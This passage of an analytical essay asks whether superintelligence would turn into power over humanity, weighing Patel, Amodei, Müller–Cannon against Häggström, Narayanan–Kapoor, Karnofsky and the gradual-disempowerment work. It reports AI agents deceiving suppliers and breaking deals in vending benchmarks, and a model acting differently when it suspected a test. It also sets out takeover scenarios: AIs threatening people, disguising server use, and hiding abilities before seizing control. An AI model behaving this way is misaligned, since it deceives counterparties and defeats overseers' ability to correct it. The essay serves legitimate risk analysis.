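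The group also argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Critics replied that the conquests owed much to European diseases and that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, answered that an AI could gain human allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war. If he is right, the conquests are still a precedent for turning better thinking into power, but they relied on thousands of people choosing to join in.

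### Authority, trust and groups

Such choices are central to the case against the idea that better thinking brings power. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who conceded the objection about Stalin, argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He writes that a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and that the president's brain by itself has little to do with it. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning.

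Patel observes that "the physicists are not running the world", and suspects that extreme power correlates even less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. He accepts that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But companies currently make AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at these tasks is only weakly related to power.

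Patel does think that intelligence benefits groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ correlates only modestly with individuals' income but strongly with how well nations do. Patel thinks this is because smarter societies cooperate more and save more.

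Critics of the national data say that many country averages come from small or unrepresentative samples. Causation may also run the other way, since better schooling, nutrition and health raise test scores. Even sound data would not show that intelligence has these spillover effects. Averaging over millions of people removes most of the luck that weakens the correlation between individuals' IQ and income, so national averages could be more strongly correlated even if nobody's intelligence benefited anyone else.

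Patel's conclusion doesn't depend on these figures. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the usual capitalist ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world.

### What the human evidence can show

Patel's evidence about individuals is weakened by a statistical problem called *restriction of range*. A cause that varies little within a group will look unimportant there, even if it matters a great deal over larger differences. Height, for example, may predict little about who scores most in a professional basketball league, where nearly everyone is tall. Similarly, people differ fairly little in intelligence compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

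Suppose that intelligence and power have a correlation of 0.8 over a wide range of minds, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Within a group of similar minds, the correlation is

r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation over the wide range, and u is the standard deviation of intelligence within the group divided by the standard deviation over the wide range. If the standard deviation among people is a fifth of that over the wide range, u is 0.2, and the correlation among people is 0.16 ÷ √0.3856, or about 0.26.

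The correlation is lower in the narrow group because intelligence varies less there, while luck, ambition and family connections vary as much as in the wide range. If power has a standard deviation of 1 over the wide range, intelligence contributes 0.8 and everything else contributes 0.6, because their squares add up to 1. In the narrow group, intelligence contributes only 0.16, and everything else still contributes 0.6.

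A correlation of 0.26 fits Patel's remark about physicists quite well. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone who is one in a billion for power would be about six standard deviations above average. Their expected intelligence would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of around 123, which many physicists would exceed.

Under the same assumptions, a person one standard deviation more intelligent than average would have about a 57% chance of being more powerful than a randomly chosen person. An AI ten standard deviations above the human average would have about a 97% chance.

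A weak link between intelligence and power among people is therefore compatible with a strong link over larger gaps in intelligence, but it isn't evidence for one. The human data would look the same if power stopped rising just above the level of the most intelligent person alive. Nobody has measured the 0.8, and the formula assumes that power rises linearly with intelligence over the whole range, that the other influences vary equally at every level of intelligence, and that the group differs from the wider range only because its members are more alike in intelligence.

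One reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. That seems very unlikely, so the link between intelligence and power is probably easier to see across a wider range of IQs. But the job may just require a minimum level of intelligence, and having more than that might do little to improve someone's chances.

Comparing species gives a much wider range, and across it the relationship does not look linear. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that brain size and complexity increased much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier increase brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between an AI and a person to that between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

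A participant in the reading group suggested that the decisive change was a better ability to store and pass on knowledge, which general intelligence may not explain. On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold after which each generation could build on the last. Today's AI models start past that threshold because they learn from what people have written. We don't know whether there is another threshold above the human level, and we can't find out by studying human careers or other animals.

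### What AI has that clever people lack

Other replies to Patel point to differences between AI and people that are largely unrelated to intelligence. One reader agreed that groups matter more than individuals, but argued that a single AI is already a group, since it can copy itself, transfer memories and share what it has learned. AI systems also communicate more easily with each other than with people. If this is right, Patel's point about groups becomes a reason to expect AI to be powerful, because an AI as inventive as Trevithick, who died poor as a lone inventor, could run as a whole nation of inventors.

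A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that human groups need different people for different tasks, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. An AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals without needing a leader. The reply assumes that the copies would share goals and work well together, which experiments can test.

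The number of AI copies and their speed should also increase as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. But the cost would fall for everyone, and they expect both attackers and defenders in computer security to use far more AI as a result. Large numbers of copies would therefore bring power mainly to those who had more copies, or better ones, than their opponents.

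An AI may also be given authority without having to win it. Observer quotes Petersson of Andon Labs as saying the company's vision is to "automate everything, every part of the organization". Its founders believe that AI-run businesses are coming regardless, and would rather be the first to run one and monitor it closely. Luna, the agent in charge of their San Francisco shop, was given its $100,000 budget and did not have to outwit anyone for it. Even if Patel is right that power comes from authority, AI could still become powerful because people keep giving it authority.

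### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts that AI will have most of these advantages and asks how much it would achieve with them. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Borrowing an idea from economics, he calls the gain from an extra unit of intelligence the *marginal return to intelligence*. This gain may be small when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

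A formula that economists use for combining two inputs shows how much depends on whether one can replace the other:

Y = (½ × Iᵖ + ½ × Rᵖ)^(1/p)

Y is output, I is intelligence, R is all other resources, and p measures how easily intelligence and other resources can replace each other. Suppose I and R both start at 1, so output is 1. If one is hard to replace with the other (p = −1), multiplying intelligence by ten raises output only to 1.82. Multiplying it by a thousand raises output to 1.998, and no amount of intelligence could raise it to 2. If one is easy to replace with the other (p = ½), the same thousandfold increase raises output to about 266. People who agree about how intelligent an AI will be can therefore disagree widely about what it will achieve if they assume different values of p.

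Amodei thinks other factors heavily limit intelligence at first, but that over time intelligence makes it easier to get around them. He lists five of these factors. He writes mainly about benefits such as cures for disease, so the last column adds what each limit would mean in a contest between an AI and people.

| Limiting factor | What more speed and more copies can do | In a contest with people |
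|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Run independent experiments at the same time, but not shorten a series in which each depends on the last | Delays both sides |
| Need for data | Help to build instruments that collect more | Favours whoever controls the data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Very little, because chaotic systems stay unpredictable | Limits both sides |
| Constraints from humans | Help to improve institutions such as clinical trials | Binds an AI only if it obeys the rules or people can enforce them |
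| Physical laws | Nothing | Limits both sides |

A limit that affects both AI and people slows down a cure for cancer, but it does not protect people from a rival AI, because power is relative. An AI that could predict the course of a war only slightly better than the opposing generals might still win it. Delays can still help people defend themselves. If an AI needs two years to build factories, people have that long to notice and stop it.

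Data is the factor that depends most on the situation. Amodei's example is particle physics, where ingenious theorists have more theories than they can test because accelerators produce so little data. A superintelligence might not do much better, except by speeding up the construction of a larger accelerator, which requires money, land and many builders.

Constraints from humans are closest to what Patel means. Amodei assumes an AI that would not want to break laws or harm people, and says that without this assumption the discussion returns to risks. His account therefore gives a reason to expect slow progress from an obedient AI, but is much less informative about how far rules would hold back a disobedient one. People can also relax these constraints, for example by letting an agent approve its own spending.

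Amodei expects high returns in some fields despite these limits. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The same few scientists also make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money.

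These returns are in knowledge, however. Whether the discoverer gains power from that knowledge depends on patents, investors and employers, as it did for Trevithick.

### AI agents in business

Running a business is a modest test of whether better thinking brings power, because an agent that makes good decisions should end up with more money. Results have improved quickly in Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a vending business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515.

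That is still only a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The estimate is a calculation, not a result from human players.

General ability predicts these balances only roughly. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch's index in November but came 12th here, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It also suspected throughout that it was being tested. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it recalled details from the research paper about the benchmark. Its poor result may therefore reflect how it behaves in tests more than how it would run a business.

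A second version of the benchmark has several models compete at one location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for both versions.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Each model earned between 12% and 27% less against rivals than the same model did alone. The exact figures are uncertain because the competition ran for only four games. GPT-6 Sol kept a clear lead in both versions, which suggests that better decisions earn more money from equal starting positions. The drop in earnings suggests that capable opponents reduce how much those decisions earn.

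All three models also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. Real suppliers who found out would probably stop dealing with such a customer, so tactics that raise a simulated balance could make a real business lose the trust that Patel thinks power depends on.

Rival agents haven't been reliable partners for each other either. In an earlier contest described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The models came from different companies, so the result is weak evidence about whether copies of one model would cooperate.

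Anthropic has tried cooperation between agents running on the same model. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a real shop in the company's office. The first version lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models, gave Claudius a web browser and a customer-tracking system, and let it see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive.

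The business largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The models, tools and instructions all changed together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better thinking.

The chief executive seems to have helped little. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. Even copies that share everything they know can therefore need a different reviewer to catch their mistakes.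 A third agent, which designed merchandise, was more successful.

Both agents were also easily manipulated by people who had far less knowledge than the model but were much better at getting their way. The agents agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, then backed out when an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. One employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had won the job. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over a version of the experiment, they got the agent to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

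Andon Labs' businesses on ordinary streets have done worse than its simulated ones. Luna estimated that the San Francisco shop needs about $500 a day in sales to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush. The shop had no customers during the September visit that Slashdot describes.

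In Stockholm, the company put an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona hired two baristas and took in more than $4,000 in the first fourteen days. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that other people could redeem for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue. The early deals may have depended on the novelty of an AI-run café, which would not last.

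Agents that start without premises or staff have earned even less. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and compete to make the most real-world profit. Eight of the websites it lists had made between zero and four sales each, and all eight had lost money, between $18 and $503 each.

None of these experiments gave a human manager the same premises and budget. But so far, large gains on tests have not brought similar gains in shops that depend on attracting strangers. Better thinking is easier to turn into money on prediction markets, because they pay automatically for accurate forecasts. A trader there, such as the Preseen developer, doesn't need customers, a landlord or a reputation.

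### Work and decisions handed to AI

Companies have bought far more work from AI as test scores have risen. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 24 points since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, however. The revenue in its accounts rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by 47% between the second and third.

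These sums probably understate how much the amount of work has grown, because prices have fallen. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped by a factor of five to ten a year since 2023. The power gained from the work went to Anthropic, which owns the money and whose managers decide how to spend it. The model that did the work controls none of the money.

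Revenue is a much poorer measure of how many decisions companies have delegated to AI. A firm that pays for a million drafts and has people approve each one has delegated a lot of work but very little authority. Even experiments designed to give AI control have kept people in charge of important steps. Anthropic withheld a payment system from Claudius so a person would check every purchase. Luna can cancel a worker's shift, but people at Andon Labs then handle the pay.

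A person can approve an AI's decisions without controlling them. A manager who accepts 99 of an AI's 100 recommendations may have checked them all and found those 99 good, or may have stopped reading them. In the second case, the AI is making the decisions, whatever the company's rules say. A company could test for this by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and recording how often managers catch it. If managers caught fewer of these each year as AI improved, authority would be moving to AI without anyone deciding to transfer it.

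### Putting a price on intelligence

Testers could measure how well better thinking converts into power by finding how much money a less capable agent would need to keep up with a more capable one. Suppose a strong model turns $500 into $15,000 in the simulated vending business, and an older model needs to start with $5,000 to reach the same balance. The strong model's better decisions are then worth as much as a tenfold increase in starting capital. Testers could repeat the comparison against rivals, and then in real shops with human managers in identical premises.

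If this ratio kept growing with each generation of models, in real markets and against opponents who also used AI, that would be good evidence that better thinking brings power. If it grew in simulations but stayed near one in real shops, Patel would be right that success depends mainly on other things. If it stayed near one for the first year and then rose, that would fit Amodei's view that intelligence takes time to get around its limits.

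The other route to power is delegation, which could be tested by comparing firms that let AI make decisions with similar firms that leave them to people. If the firms using AI consistently earned more, competition would push the rest to follow. AI could then end up making most business decisions even if no single system ever outwitted anyone, which is close to what Patel himself predicts.

These tests would work less well on an AI that was hiding its abilities, as in the secret stage of Bostrom's scenario. Such a system might run a shop competently for years without attempting anything else. Fable 5.2's suspicions in the vending simulation suggest a milder version of this problem, since a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. A model is less likely to mistake a real business with real money for a test, so results from real businesses should count for more, even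 though they take longer and cost more to collect.

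## What each definition does to the argument for catastrophic risk

Whether better thinking brings power matters most to the argument that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Writers put the argument in different ways, but the usual version runs like this:

1. Someone will build a superintelligent AI.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
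3. Gaining power helps with most goals.
4. A superintelligent AI could gain more power than people could take back.
5. So building one is gravely dangerous unless its goals are right.

One reason to believe the first premise is that machines lack some of the limits on human brains. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times as much computing power, whereas a larger human brain would require a larger birth canal. AI is therefore unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists.

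The second premise is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's examples of strange final goals are counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is only that a very intelligent agent with such a goal could exist.

The third premise concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for optimal policies in simple environments.

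These premises alone don't establish the conclusion. In a review for *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini separate the question of whether AI would seek power from the questions of whether it would get power, whether catastrophe would follow and whether people would deploy such a system anyway. The argument also assumes that developers might fail to give the AI the right goals. If they could easily give it the right goals, the conclusion would be little cause for concern.

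### Where each definition puts the doubt

The meaning of "superintelligent" has most effect on the first and fourth premises.

| Superintelligence as | Will someone build it? | Could it gain more power than people could take back? |
|---|---|---|
| Better thinking | A forecast about technology | Needs evidence that better thinking brings power |
| Success at goals | A forecast about technology, though nobody can calculate the exact score | Needs evidence that average success carries over to a world where people start with the power |
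| Measured capability | Testers can check | Does not follow from the scores |
| Power | A forecast about technology and human defences together | True by definition |

If superintelligence means better thinking, a brilliant machine on a sealed computer qualifies. The definition doesn't require the machine to be able to get out, earn money or win a war, so anyone who uses it has to argue for these abilities separately. The shops and cafés that AI agents have run so far provide little evidence for them, though they are also weak evidence about a machine far cleverer than those agents.

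Legg and Hutter's definition fits the middle steps of the argument, because a high score doesn't imply kind goals and gathering resources often raises the score. But their formula compares agents that start from equal positions. In the real world, people already control the armies, the courts and the power switches, while an AI might start with a rented server. An AI that would beat any government from an equal start could still lose from that weaker position.

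A definition based on tests makes the first premise unusually easy to settle. If "superintelligent" means scoring above the best experts on 95% of a fixed list of tasks, testers can determine when a system qualifies. But the tests don't measure the system's goals or whether it could defeat people who were trying to stop it.

If superintelligence means enough power to defeat humanity, the fourth premise is true by definition, and any doubt about it becomes doubt about the first. Rising test scores are then much weaker evidence that superintelligence is coming, because its arrival also depends on how well people defend themselves.

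The choice of definition doesn't change how dangerous the future is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds an AI that thinks far better than any group of experts, and a 25% chance that such an AI could overpower humanity. The chance of both is 20%. Under the power definition, the chance that someone builds a superintelligent AI is only 20%, or more if an AI could overpower people without thinking better than they do. The fourth premise is then certain, and the total is the same as before. Combining the 80% from one definition with the certainty from the other is a mistake that makes the danger look four times as likely as it is. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by multiplying 20% by 25%, which counts the same doubt twice.

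A definition can also cast doubt on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom's 1998 definition required wisdom, though his 2014 definition did not. A machine with that wisdom might not want to devote itself to making paperclips. A broader version of this objection also applies to the 2014 definition.

### The charge of equivocation

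Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a shorter version of the argument equivocates, meaning that it uses a word in two senses and works only if the reader doesn't notice. This version has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

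"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" argues that an AI needs *general intelligence*, meaning more of the kind humans have, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a goal that someone else has set. Bostrom explains "intelligence" in roughly this way when he states the thesis. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion that AI poses a catastrophic risk doesn't follow from them.

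Müller and Cannon then try using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises, and find orthogonality doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to think it a poor way to spend a life. A machine that is much better than people at thinking should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon doubt that the AI would be dangerous if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises of the argument. Go programs already play far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. A dangerous program would have to look beyond the game and recognize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that the battle isn't worth winning. An AI that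 could think as broadly as the general should also be able to ask whether its own goal is worth pursuing.

They illustrate this with an imaginary system called AlphaGo+++. The argument for catastrophe requires that the system can think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no good reason why it would be capable of the first thought but not the second.

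One answer is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so what is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of a generally intelligent machine. Müller and Cannon reply that orthogonality would then hold for only part of the machine's thinking, and the rest might still lead it to change its goals.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the argument for catastrophic risk. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by that same goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and which is considering protecting ecosystems instead, would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and would nearly always keep the old one. It might switch if a stronger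 AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find but offered to maintain 10¹⁷ of them in return for a change of goal, because switching would then result in more paperclips.

Häggström also notes that "capable of thinking" something could mean being able to consider it or being able to believe it. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but whether it would agree depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means winning fewer games, the claim is false, and greater intelligence makes a system less likely to believe false things. Häggström compares it to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

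Häggström has the stronger argument about where to draw the line. The thoughts on the dangerous side are predictions about what leads to winning, and an AI needs predictions like these whatever its goal is. Some of the thoughts Müller and Cannon put on the other side are also partly predictions, such as that stabbing a person hurts them. A capable AI would have to know this to foresee how people would react, but it could know it without caring, just as a con artist can know that a fraud will hurt the victim and not care.

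Häggström admits he could be wrong if what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. It combines three claims: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. If all three hold, a superintelligent AI built to make paperclips would give up that goal and do whatever morality requires. Häggström doubts that they all hold, but concedes that his account of stable goals partly assumes they don't. He adds that people might not be safe even if they do. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure, in which case an AI might turn human brains into something that feels more of it.

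Müller and Cannon consider a similar reply, in which the AI sees what is right but has no motivation to do it. They object that this claim needs its own defence. Their objection is fair, but anyone who expects intelligence to make AI safe equally needs to defend the opposite view, that moral knowledge always motivates.

A careful version of the argument therefore does not equivocate, but it still has two weaknesses. One is that it assumes the AI has a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else, including proposals to change that goal. Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want. An AI trained on human writing might be confused in the same way, and its goals could then drift for better or worse. He credits Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that an AI's goals might change but settle in one of a limited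 number of places. Developers would then need to know where a goal would end up as well as where it started.

The other weakness is that orthogonality means only that an AI could have almost any goal, not that a bad one is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then use a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Developers don't choose goals at random, so to know how likely a bad one is, we need evidence about how training shapes what AI systems try to do, and no definition of superintelligence provides it.

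Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They deny that such AI would be superintelligence, but that distinction matters little to anyone mainly worried about the damage.

### From capability to power to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor leave intelligence out of the argument. In their chain, capability leads to power and power leads to loss of control, so breaking either step would prevent loss of control. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that people who fear superintelligence have largely given up on keeping power from a very capable AI and rely instead on *alignment*, which means making sure that a powerful AI doesn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power.

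They distrust alignment mainly because a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing team or from a criminal who wants someone's password. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the criminal whichever model wrote the message. They would use similar defences against an AI with bad aims of its own, along with limited permissions, regular audits and automatic cut-offs.

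The email example is a stronger argument against relying on alignment to prevent misuse than against relying on it to prevent a takeover. The criminal's plan exists outside the model, which has no access to it. If an AI has dangerous aims, those aims are in the model, where developers can at least look for them and try to train them away.

In a separate argument about AI with bad aims, Narayanan and Kapoor say that organisations hand over authority in stages, and that a system has to do well at each stage before it gets to the next. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. The argument works against an AI that takes instructions too literally, but less well against one that behaves properly until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such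 deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it as well as to make it possible.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. But a risk can be speculative in this sense and still be large, and until the measurements come in, people have to act on their best estimate.

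How well the first step can be blocked also depends on the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo. They accept that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Harm from an AI that gradually came to shape a company's decisions would be similarly hard to prove. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for this argument because armies and their rivals both have a strong reason to give capable systems power.

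The choice between the two steps affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available so that no one group can dominate and defenders have good tools. They acknowledge that this could release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. Restricting AI to a few closely watched developers might contain one but would concentrate power in their hands.

### Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs

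So far, the argument has involved an AI that is better than people at something, but Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers alone (*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Cold Takes, 2022). He sets aside why they would want to and asks whether they could if they tried together.

His estimate starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He imagines a company developing an AI around 2036 that can do roughly any job a person can do remotely. Using a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each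 one.

The number of copies depends on how much compute training takes. Suppose the training computers could run 300 million copies for a year. If better methods cut the compute needed for training a hundredfold but left the compute needed to run the model unchanged, the smaller set of computers needed for training could run only three million, though the company could buy more computers. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* observes that a company already starts up a small civilisation's worth of copies when it releases a model, though today's copies don't all work together.

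A definition that compares one machine with one person would not cover this danger, because no single copy is smarter than a capable human. Genewein and colleagues' definition might cover it, because 300 million copies working together for a year would supply 1,500 times the 200,000 person-years in its threshold. The copies would still need enough expertise, and the work would have to divide well among them.

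Karnofsky's argument doesn't require AIs to think better than people, but it does require them to cooperate with each other. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will restrain each other. Cold Takes answers that this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against people. That is true, but the argument assumes from the outset that they will. Models from different companies broke their agreements with each other in the vending simulations, and nobody knows whether millions of copies of one model would stay united through a long and secret conflict.

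Another objection is that people could switch off the computers. Karnofsky thinks the AIs could pay, persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work. They might wait until they ran much of the economy, much as a population may look peaceful until a revolution could succeed. He expects some warning signs, but doubts that people would act on them in time. This argument is about how AIs could turn their abilities into power, and it relies on their numbers rather than on exceptional intelligence. The AIs would find this much harder in a world that kept track of where its computers were and what they were doing.

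### Losing influence without a takeover

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three senses of "loss of control" distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Karnofsky's scenario is domination, but the other two could happen without an attack.

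*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Most people have money to spend because their work is useful. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies have less reason to pay people and, over time, less reason to make what people want.

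Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and rulers have to consider that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Some states funded by oil revenue are already less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes, and a state funded by AI profits might be too. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. This limit on culture would weaken if machines could keep such ideas going.

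Fixing one of these systems can put more strain on another. A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But the state would then no longer depend on its citizens, who would rely on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little say, from a worse one in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

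This argument doesn't depend on orthogonality or power-seeking, since each AI could do exactly what its owner asked. It doesn't depend on superior thinking either, since a company will replace a worker with an AI that is slightly worse but far cheaper. Someone watching for a machine that outthinks the best experts could therefore miss the process. So could someone watching for one very powerful machine, because the influence people lost would be spread across millions of systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.

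The process could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI. Those teams could win with cheaper work, even if it reflected human values less well.

Critics think the account leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account's feedback loops all make things worse, and that society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. People who lose their jobs or their say in government tend to organise, and Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major social conflict before the technology has its full effect. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but argue that companies made rich by AI would use their money to weaken it. Neither side has shown whether public resistance would be strong enough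 to overcome those companies' efforts.

People read the history of monarchy, a small test case, as evidence either that humans could lose power to AI gradually or that AI could seize it. The British tax office still collects money in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it, and human officials could become figureheads in the same way. But English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, which looks more like a takeover.

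Another objection is that the danger largely disappears if AI systems are aligned with the people they serve. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that this danger is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from a few people seizing extreme power. On this view, people could get more of what they want by handing decisions to a trustworthy AI, just as a patient may do better by leaving the details to a good surgeon. An aligned AI could also warn its users that they were losing influence.

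A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replies, in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that good advice to each person may not solve a problem that people have to solve together. Countries in an arms race might all have excellent AI diplomats and still fail to agree, because each diplomat would also be better at making threats and finding loopholes. The researcher is unsure, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. One way to start testing this would be to give increasingly capable models the same negotiations and measure how often they reach a deal.

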